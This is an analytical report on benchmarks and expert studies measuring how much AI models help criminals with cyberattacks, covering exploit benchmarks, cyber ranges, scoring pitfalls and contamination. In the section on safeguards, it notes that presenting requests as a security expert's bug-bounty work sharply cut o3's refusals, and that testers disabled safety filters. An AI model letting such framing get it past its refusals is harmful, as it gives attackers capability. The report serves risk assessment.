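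Memorisation makes a full score harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues chose competitions that had published their puzzles with detailed solutions, which helped them check that every task was solvable. Nearly half of the tasks were too new for most of the models they tested to have seen, but recent models have training data that runs into 2026. Remembered solutions could explain some of the improvement, though probably not most of it, because Mythos Preview also finds previously unknown flaws in real software.

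### One step of an attack on a large company

When Murray and colleagues did their study, the best models could consistently solve only tasks with first solve times of up to about half an hour. In their risk scenario, a criminal group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gets in with spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person) and installs malware. It then moves through the network, gains administrator rights, and either steals data or money or demands a ransom.

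The scenario has six risk factors: the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that the phishing works, the chance that the group develops and deploys its malware, the chance that it then achieves its goals, and the damage per successful attack. Murray and colleagues estimated only how AI changes the fourth, the malware step. They chose it because it is close to programming, for which several benchmarks exist. That made it convenient to study, but doesn't show that these groups need the most help with malware.

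They told the experts that a group without AI succeeds at this step 25% of the time. The figure came from professional forecasters in a separate, then-unpublished study. With that baseline, AI could at most quadruple the expected harm by improving this step alone.

The experts also had to assume that the group could use the model's full abilities, either by getting around its restrictions or by running its own copy. A complete risk model would have to include the chance that a group could do this. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, but only half of the groups could use its full abilities, the average chance would be 37.5%.

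Murray and colleagues then picked five Cybench tasks, with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each, they asked how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest task its model could solve. The question relies on first solve time being a good measure of difficulty. If a model that solves a four-hour task can also solve nearly all the quicker ones, the hardest task it solves is a fair summary of its ability.

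The researchers looked for tasks that were mainly offensive and related to malware, but the five they chose meet those criteria only loosely. In the easiest, the model analyses someone else's malicious script, which is ordinary work for a defender. The other four involve exploiting flaws or getting past filters. None of the five requires the model to write malware that stays hidden on a company's computers, and one expert noted that finding flaws would not help a group evade software that detects intruders.

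### The IDEA protocol

To collect the estimates, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, a procedure for expert elicitation that works remotely. The letters stand for its four stages:

- **Investigate.** Each expert reads the material and makes an estimate alone. This prevents the first or most senior person to speak from setting the number for everyone.
- **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates and reasons. They clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
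- **Estimate.** Each expert gives a final number, which may differ from the first.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final numbers mathematically, here by taking the mean.

IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts also revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that the discussion stage makes answers more accurate. One expert first gave 75% for the easiest task and changed it to 30% after the discussion. The other first answers were between 25% and 35%, so that expert had probably misunderstood the question.

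The workshop lasted two hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down an estimate, five minutes to talk and two and a half minutes to decide on a final number. That is very little time to assess a puzzle that took the fastest team five and a half hours to solve, and Murray and colleagues list the short deliberation among the study's limitations.

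Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of those could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two experts who had misread the question. The published data contain estimates from seven people for the two easiest tasks but from only five for the other three. SaferAI's later, larger study had nine experts. One of the study's authors took part in the Murray study, as did Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who had argued a month earlier that cyber benchmarks don't capture real-world risk.

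### Two groups, two answers

To keep the discussions manageable, the organisers divided the experts into two groups and put colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. Both groups received the same material. These are the averages of the final estimates that the study publishes for each expert:

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
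|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun: find hidden strings in a malicious script | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools: exploit a memory flaw in a small program | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable: get past filters on what a user can type | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail: escape from a restricted environment | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF: get past a firewall that protects a website | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

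Murray and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the experts' estimates, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed. They concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the expected harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times in the second.

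The combined figures hide how divided the experts were. For the hardest task, the three people in Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both gave 38%. The average was 58%, and the combined range of 40% to 65% contains none of the five answers. Group A's estimates imply almost three times the baseline harm, and Group B's imply one and a half times.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would give them something they lack. Its members also thought the harder tasks resembled real work. One member had seen fairly capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid firewalls like the one in Frog WAF, and saw a model's ability to get past it as a sign of broad ability.

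Group B argued that real malware development is "messy" and involves many problems that affect one another, whereas a puzzle is a single problem with a clear solution. A model could therefore excel at the puzzles and still hardly change how often a whole operation succeeds. The group added that few people know how to build the software that makes a model effective. One member admitted they could not solve the four-hour puzzle in four hours, but raised the estimate only from 30% to 33%, because building such tools "is still hard".

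The discussions may have widened the gap. In the last round, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how much it resembled a real network. But the groups already differed in their first, individual answers about the second task, which ranged from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25% to 30% in Group B. The groups were too small to separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of who was in each group.

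Later events have weakened one of Group B's arguments. Criminals no longer need to build their own tools, since they can use a ready-made agent such as Claude Code, and Sperisen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI had made offensive skills accessible to novices. The argument about messy work is stronger, because results on five separate puzzles don't show how well a model would perform in a long operation where one mistake can spoil everything. Group A had to assume that skill at puzzles carries over to such work, and Cybench does not test that assumption.

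### How the questions shaped the answers

The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. One said they gave the last task a higher number because it seemed harder than the one before. Part of the upward slope may therefore come from the order of the questions. Showing each expert the tasks in a different order would have helped to separate the effect of order from the effect of difficulty.

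Difficulty for humans is also an imperfect guide to usefulness for criminals. Some puzzles take a long time because they are tedious, and others depend on one piece of specialised knowledge. Unbreakable took the fastest team three times as long as Network Tools, but an expert in Group A thought it needed more patience than creativity and gave it a lower estimate, 40% instead of 45%. The group's average estimate was also lower, whereas a formula that converts first solve time into risk would have produced a higher one.

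The experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the attackers had and how well they could use a model. The scenario did not specify these things, so each expert had to make their own assumptions. The experts also differed on whether "can solve" meant once or every time. By Anthropic's original count, Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the first reading and 93% on the second.

The experts estimated how often criminals would succeed at the malware step with a model whose hardest solvable task was Frog WAF. Today's leading models have saturated Cybench and can do much more, so the study doesn't support saying that criminals with access to them succeed 40% to 65% of the time. At most, the Frog WAF estimates give a lower limit for these models, and the two groups' estimates of that limit differ widely. Nobody has measured how often real criminals succeed at this step, so neither group's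 estimate can be checked against actual outcomes.

### Why more puzzles would not settle it

Murray and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what they call the inference gap, the distance between a test result and its meaning in the real world. For cyber risk, they write, "building more CTFs won't help". Harder CTFs would fix saturation by separating Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview again, but they would not have brought the two groups together, because both already accepted that the imagined model could solve Frog WAF. Their estimates of what followed from that still differed by more than 30 percentage points.

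The researchers want future benchmarks to measure the difficulty of each task, as Cybench does. Without that measure, a rise in score from 50% to 60% might mean that a model has solved a few more easy tasks or that it has done something no model could do before. A smooth range of difficulty also makes it less likely that a large gain in real ability will produce only a small gain in score.

To narrow the gap itself, they recommend tests closer to the step in question, such as uplift studies, which are controlled experiments where only some participants get a model. Experts would still have to judge how closely the experiment resembles a real attack, but that involves less guesswork than extrapolating from a puzzle about a firewall.

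They also suggest combining tests whose weaknesses are unrelated. Two sets of puzzles share a weakness, so if Group B is right, both will exaggerate the risk and their agreement means little. A set of puzzles and an uplift study are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

Finally, they suggest studying the disagreement directly. The workshop recorded what the experts believed but not what would have changed their minds. Group B might have raised its estimates after seeing a model sustain a long operation without help. Group A might have lowered its estimates if novices using a model that solves hard puzzles still failed to produce working malware. If experts stated such conditions in advance, test designers would know which experiments are worth paying for.

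## Benchmarks built on real software vulnerabilities

The software that companies run is far larger than a capture-the-flag puzzle, its flaws are accidental, and some of them are useless to an attacker. Researchers therefore began building tests from real flaws well before models saturated Cybench. One source is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has found more than 13,000 flaws since 2016 by running open-source programs on random inputs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) turns 1,507 of these flaws into tasks. The median program has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the relevant code.

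### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching

Real flaws let testers separate four abilities that a puzzle tends to mix together. Finding a flaw means searching code without knowing what is wrong with it. Reproducing a known flaw means writing an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program. Exploiting a flaw means using it to get something an attacker wants, such as private files or the power to run commands on the victim's computer. Patching a flaw means changing the code to remove it without breaking anything else.

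Models can be good at one of these and poor at another. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave three leading models of early 2026 the same 920 flaws in two ways. With an input that set off the flaw in hand, the models wrote a working patch 83% to 87% of the time. When they had to find a flaw, reproduce it and patch it without help, they succeeded 38% to 66% of the time, within a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Patching cost them very little. GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of the tasks and finished with a valid patch in 65.9%. (A few patches only silenced the crash and left the underlying mistake in place, which the automatic checks did not notice.)

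The attacker who broke into the kitchen wholesaler needed only the ability to exploit the server's flaw, because the flaw and its patch were already public. An espionage group that wants a zero-day also needs the ability to find one.

### BountyBench and the price of a bug

Many organisations pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 40 flaws that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. They rebuilt the 25 affected systems, including their databases, and a single addition took up to tens of hours. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, a customer could delete another organisation's project because the software never checked whose project it was.

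Each flaw provides three tasks:

- In *Detect*, the model gets the code and the running system and has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The exploit counts if it works on the current version and fails on a version with one of the known flaws patched, or if it visibly damages the system, for example by making the server unavailable.
- In *Exploit*, the model also gets the details of the flaw. It has to achieve a specific effect, such as deleting a particular project in Lunary.
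- In *Patch*, the model changes the code. The researchers' own exploit then has to fail, while the system's normal functions have to keep working.

Detect's scoring gives a model no credit for discovering an unreported flaw unless the model's exploit does visible damage.

The researchers tested eight agents with up to three attempts per task. Five of them show the range:

| Agent (spring 2025) | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
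|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90% ($14,152) |
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 5% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
| Researchers' agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60% ($11,285) |
| Researchers' agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% ($0) | 55% | 50% ($4,420) |

Each dollar figure is the sum of the bounties for the tasks an agent completed. This corrects one weakness of a plain percentage, in which a $10 bug counts as much as a $30,485 bug. None of the totals includes the largest bounty, which is worth more than twice as much as all 36 flaws that o4-mini patched. The paper's headline sums, $69,508 of patches and $9,700 of detected flaws, are less useful because they add up the results of all eight agents and so count a bug again each time another agent solves it.

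A bounty also reflects what an organisation chose to pay for a report, not the harm an attack would cause. A criminal might make far more from the same flaw, or nothing, which is why Zhang and colleagues put no dollar value on the Exploit tasks. SaferAI later used BountyBench as an input to its risk models, but the bounties can't be used as estimates of the harm per successful attack.

Telling the agents which category of weakness to look for raised the value of the flaws they detected from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so anyone with enough money could run an agent once for each.

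All of these agents are now old. The best scores on CyberGym have nearly quadrupled since 2025, so the Detect and Exploit columns are probably a poor guide to current models. Scores in the Patch column already had almost no room to improve.

### Four tests compared

Three other benchmarks focus on exploitation. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 flaws in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the component of Chrome and Edge that runs the programs embedded in web pages. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also covers V8, along with ordinary programs and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

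| | CyberGym | CVE-Bench | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reproduce a flaw | Attack a web application | Get as far as possible with a flaw in V8 | Use a flaw to run forbidden code |
| Number of flaws | 1,507 | 40 | 41 | 898 |
| What the model gets | Code and a description | The running application, with or without a description | Code, a description and the patch | Code, a description and an input that sets off the flaw |
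| What counts | The old version crashes and the patched one doesn't | One of a fixed set of attacks succeeds | The share of 16 capabilities shown | The model recovers a hidden string by way of the given flaw |
| Best early score | 22% | 12.5% | 74% | 17% |
| Recent high score | 86% | 90% | 100% | 42% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, set the CyberGym score in June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.3-Codex set the 90% score in February, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). GPT-6 Astra set both the 100% score, announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the 42.4% score, listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

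These numbers measure growth only roughly. The early 22% on CyberGym comes from a sample of 300 tasks, and Tech Jacks Solutions, which tracks the scores, warns against charting it alongside results on all 1,507. The CVE-Bench score is a bigger problem because OpenAI used the original version of the test and 34 of its 40 tasks, although an audit had found faults in that version's checks for whether an attack worked. The maintainers corrected these faults in version 2.0 and later replaced one of the criteria, so a new model's score on the current version would not be comparable with the 90%.

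### How ExploitBench grades partial progress

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, as Cybench does with its subtasks. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous. A security boundary, the V8 sandbox, separates tier 3 from tier 2. V8 keeps a web page's data in this fenced-off part of memory so that a flaw in V8 does not immediately expose the rest of the computer.

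A model gets credit for a tier on a given flaw if at least one of three runs reaches that tier. Each run allows up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action. Programs do all the grading, and they change the details each time so that a model can't pass by copying an earlier answer.

| Tier | What the model has shown | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
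| 5 | It can reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | It can set off the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | It has some control over memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | It can see or change things outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | It can take over the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tier 5 takes little effort, since the patch shows where the flaw was. The models differ more on the harder tiers. Most of those generally available in May 2026 could crash V8 on many of the flaws, but the sandbox stopped them almost every time. GPT-5.5 reached tier 1 on one flaw, but it ran its own code there only when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex instead of their own software. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

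The percentage that companies usually quote includes credit for the lower tiers. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* cites an OpenAI table that gives Mythos Preview 74.2%, although the model completed only 44% of the exploits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% in a British and American government assessment without completing any. GPT-6 Astra's 100% means it gained complete control on all 41 flaws. A risk model should count only complete exploits in the chance of success, because most criminals cannot use a partial one. A skilled attacker might finish one by hand, though, and the middle tiers are useful as an early warning. Lee and Brumley wrote that the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models indicated what the public models would soon reach.

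### Why 82% and 26% can describe the same model

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8% on CyberGym and 25.95% on ExploitGym. Most of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, but ExploitGym measures what the model can do after the flaw has been triggered. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which would be a correct answer in CyberGym. It then has to work out how the program arranges its memory while it runs, gain control of the program in small steps and keep it from crashing in the process.

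High scores on CVE-Bench fit the same explanation. Lee and Brumley describe attacks on web applications as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the database or doesn't. CVE-Bench also includes only flaws rated critical, whereas some of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit. The highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown, but it is at least 42%.

The choice of flaws can affect a benchmark's results more than the difficulty of the target. With V8's standard protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185, or 9%, in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplies the patch and counts the best of three runs. Its flaws also qualify for a $10,000 payment from Google for a working exploit, while many of ExploitGym's came from automated searches that also find harmless crashes. A modeller estimating the chance that AI can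 exploit a browser flaw could use either figure, and the results would differ by a factor of almost five.

ExploitGym's scoring rule also lowers its scores, because a run counts only if the model uses the flaw it was given. A second model checks this by reading the record of the run. Mythos Preview recovered the hidden string in 226 tasks, but it used a different flaw in 69 of them, so its official score was 157. The rule makes models easier to compare, but it excludes successes that would also be useful to an attacker.

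ExploitGym's scores are also higher because its main results come from programs with their standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Ordinary defences still stopped most of these exploits in May 2026, though by no means all.

### Known flaws in the training data

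All of these benchmarks use flaws that are already public, so a model may have read about them in training. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ends. In CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and Shi and colleagues got the same result for CyberGym-E2E. These checks are weak, however. GPT-4.1's 5.6% is eight solved tasks out of 142, and with so few, a real drop of a third could easily be mistaken for chance.

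GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI did not fully trust the result because of possible contamination. It therefore assembled a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's account of OpenAI's figures. Memorization is the most obvious explanation for Astra's lower score, but the newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI may have counted only complete exploits. Memorization can't explain everything Astra did, because during the test it also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit.

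### Money, patience and software

A score also depends on how much money and time the testers allow. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% of the tasks on a budget of $1 per task, 19.2% on $10 and 34.1% with no spending limit. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the standard two hours. Testers have to limit their spending across 898 tasks, but a criminal who hopes for a ransom of $140,000 can afford to spend far more than $10 on one flaw.

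Models often stop before they have spent the money budgeted for a run. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that two open-weight models ended more than 90% of their ExploitBench runs themselves, often because they had concluded that the goal was impossible. Kang and colleagues wrote software that tells the model to continue and, if it keeps stopping, restarts it from a summary of its work. The summary marks each claim that something is impossible as unproven. On 21 of the tasks, the software raised the score of one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from 32.4% to 67.0% without further training.

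Other software differences can affect scores as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the CyberGym-E2E tasks in Claude Code, which searches files for the relevant lines, and 5.4% in OpenHands, an agent program that reads whole files. In a separate experiment on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley added reminders to keep going. GPT-5.5's count of flaws at tier 3 rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8. OpenAI reported a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, about twice the 13.4% in the ExploitGym paper. OpenAI may have allowed more time, used different settings or counted exploits of other flaws.

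### Safeguards switched off

Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym through special programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their safety filters for approved researchers. Most customers can't use the models in this form. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88% of them before the model had taken any action.

That is a strong result, but it applies to requests that made no effort to hide their purpose. BountyBench has an example of how much presentation can matter. OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time inside Codex and 0.37% of the time inside the researchers' own agent, which addressed it as a security expert working on a bug bounty. (These were refusals by the model itself, which are probably easier to talk around than a separate filter.)

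The experts in the Cybench study had to assume that criminals could use a model's full ability. That assumption is fairly safe for models that anyone can download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government assessment, but it completed none of the ExploitBench exploits. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 of 41. In mid-2026, the most capable models were therefore the hardest for criminals to use. Withholding special training for cyberattacks would not necessarily preserve that gap. Anthropic says it gave Claude Opus 5 no such training, and noze lists that model at 22% on ExploitGym.

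### The parts of an attack that these tests miss

These benchmarks measure the weaponization and exploitation stages of the Cyber Kill Chain. In ATT&CK, they relate to Initial Access through a flawed server or browser, and to Privilege Escalation, which ExploitGym's Linux tasks effectively test. These steps matter because exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in among the breaches that Verizon studied. The tests are most relevant to the weeks between a patch's release and its installation. A model that can turn a patch into a working exploit in an afternoon makes that delay much more dangerous, though this ability adds little if a working exploit is already circulating.

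These benchmarks don't measure a model's ability to attack by other routes. ExploitBench includes no social engineering, so a model with a perfect score may or may not be able to write a convincing phishing message. The model also doesn't choose its target. Someone has already picked the program, confirmed that it has a flaw and, in most cases, described the flaw. A real attacker has to work out which of thousands of companies runs the vulnerable version and could pay.

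Stealth is missing too. In ExploitGym, the model can reset the target to a clean state and try again as often as time allows without setting off an alarm. At the wholesaler, even a part-time technician might notice a server that crashed 40 times in an evening. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that current models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so the omission probably makes models look more dangerous than they are in a closely monitored network. Lee and Brumley also leave out reliability on computers whose exact software the attacker doesn't know, and everything needed to turn an exploit into a usable weapon. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

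### Scores and real exploitation

The best evidence that these scores predict performance outside the benchmarks concerns finding flaws. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the current versions of 431 programs, without hints. GPT-5, which had scored 22% on CyberGym, found 22 zero-days, and GPT-4.1, which had scored 9%, found seven. The higher-scoring model found more, though this compares only two models.

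There is no such comparison for exploitation by criminals, only a trend. By mid-November 2026, the year's count of newly recorded flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, as Clubic reported that month in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

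If the share held at 1.4%, attackers exploited 1,400 different flaws out of 100,000, about twice as many as in 2025, when 1.4% of the total was fewer than 700. AI-built exploits could explain the increase, as could better detection or the larger number of flaws attackers had to choose from.

Criminals use only 1.4% of the flaws on record, while leading models can exploit a far larger share of those in ExploitGym. The two collections differ, but the contrast suggests that something other than the difficulty of writing an exploit protects most software. Attackers need only a few good flaws in products that many companies run, and they ignore the rest. The 1.4% is a share of flaws rather than attacks. One exploited flaw may have a single victim and another a hundred thousand, so the number of attempts and their chance of success can't be derived from this figure.

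## Cyber ranges, which test whole intrusions

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one computer, and much of the work of an intrusion comes after that. To test whether a model can do that work, researchers use cyber ranges, simulated networks where it can safely attempt a whole intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with adapted capture-the-flag puzzles and then built its own ranges. Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the puzzles were too simple and took too little account of defenders watching for intruders.

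In a range, unlike in a puzzle, the model has to find out which computers exist and decide which to attack first. It may find a password on one machine and need it hours later on another. It also has to recognize when a route leads nowhere, and then go back. Irregular lists failures that tests of single tasks tend to miss, such as choosing the wrong branch, planning a route into a dead end and acting on false beliefs about the network.

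### How small errors add up

A model that succeeds at 95% of the steps in an attack sounds like a competent attacker. To complete the attack, however, it needs every step:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% would hardly stand out in a test of single tasks, but it almost quadruples the number of completed 32-step attacks.

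The table understates the chances of a model that can retry a failed step. If the model succeeds half the time and gets five independent attempts, it will get past the step 97% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake, though.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. It has about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

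A run normally ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that this many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If real networks were as easy to take over as this one, a criminal whose model succeeded once in ten attempts would pay about $850 per takeover at $85 a run.

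The first model to complete the attack was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Completed runs |
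|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's average progress is only slightly higher than Opus 4.6's, but Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. Without that complete run, Kimi K3's average would be about 15. The best US model finished far more often than Kimi K3, though the difference in skill might be small. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing one run in ten would correspond to a 93% success rate per step, and finishing seven in ten to 99%.

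The steps vary in difficulty. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI, a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot sustain a long operation. The two models did about equally well on AISI's shorter tasks, which hints at the second explanation, but AISI considers the comparison weak because it has few ranges. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 also struggled mainly with long chains of dependent steps in a different set of scenarios.

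A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

As in the exploit benchmarks, the scores depend on the token budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. AISI gave some older models, such as GPT-4o, only 10 million tokens, which makes the improvement since then look somewhat larger than it was. Even so, the improvement has been fast. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, in a simulated attack on a company, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months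 earlier. Models did much worse at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted, so a solution is guaranteed to exist. AISI built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

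Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It gives three caveats: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. These caveats weaken the comparison with a real company more than the comparison with The Last Ones, which had no security team either. Finding an attack route that nobody planted is a real advance over following a planted one.

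OpenAI's best models may already have saturated Zero Energy, going from completing it in none of their attempts to all of them in a single generation. Cybench took longer to saturate.

Other models still score differently on Zero Energy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new, better-protected ranges, but neither model completed AISI's hardest range (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and it judges that the gap has broadly held.

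### Networks full of dead ends

Two other tests make the model choose among more possibilities. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University built *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026), which anyone can download and run. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private so that no model can have seen them in training.

| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | One company network | Eight company networks and 15 web applications | Ten long scenarios modelled on real incidents |
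| What makes it hard | 32 steps in a row | Most computers lead nowhere | Several possible routes, and simulated employees |
| Defences | None | Antivirus, decoys and a simulated defender in some networks | Monitoring tools that react to the attacker |
| A high score | 7 of 10 runs completed | 31.7% of tasks inside the networks | 59% average success |

AgentCyberRange's eight networks contain 156 computers, of which only 43 belong to an intended route. At the hardest level, the model receives only the address of its entry point. At easier levels, it also gets a map of the network, and then details of the weaknesses. The model has two hours and up to 500 actions.

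GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks without hints and 46.3% with the most detailed hints. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15%, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to continue, and four Chinese models completed between 6% and 13%. GPT-5.5 also finished about 30% of its runs in The Last Ones, but that figure isn't comparable with the 31.7% because it counts complete takeovers of a single network rather than smaller tasks spread over eight.

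Liu and colleagues found that the models wasted much of their effort on computers with no useful weakness and failed to connect their discoveries. One intended route led from a company's internal wiki to a password stored there, then to the company's source code, and finally to an unknown flaw in one of its programs. The models broke into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, as an experienced human tester would have, so they never found the password.

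Results also varied from run to run. In one attempt GPT-5.5 attacked a server with a ready-made tool and failed. In another it wrote its own exploit for the same server and got in.

For CyScenarioBench, Irregular analyses real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes and what each one requires. It then builds a new network around each tree. Simulated employees respond to attempts to manipulate them, and some are more suspicious than others. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in a recording of a meeting.

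This benchmark offers the clearest evidence that skill at single steps is not enough. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at 80% of Irregular's tasks in vulnerability research but completed none of the scenarios, as Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two later models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
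| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

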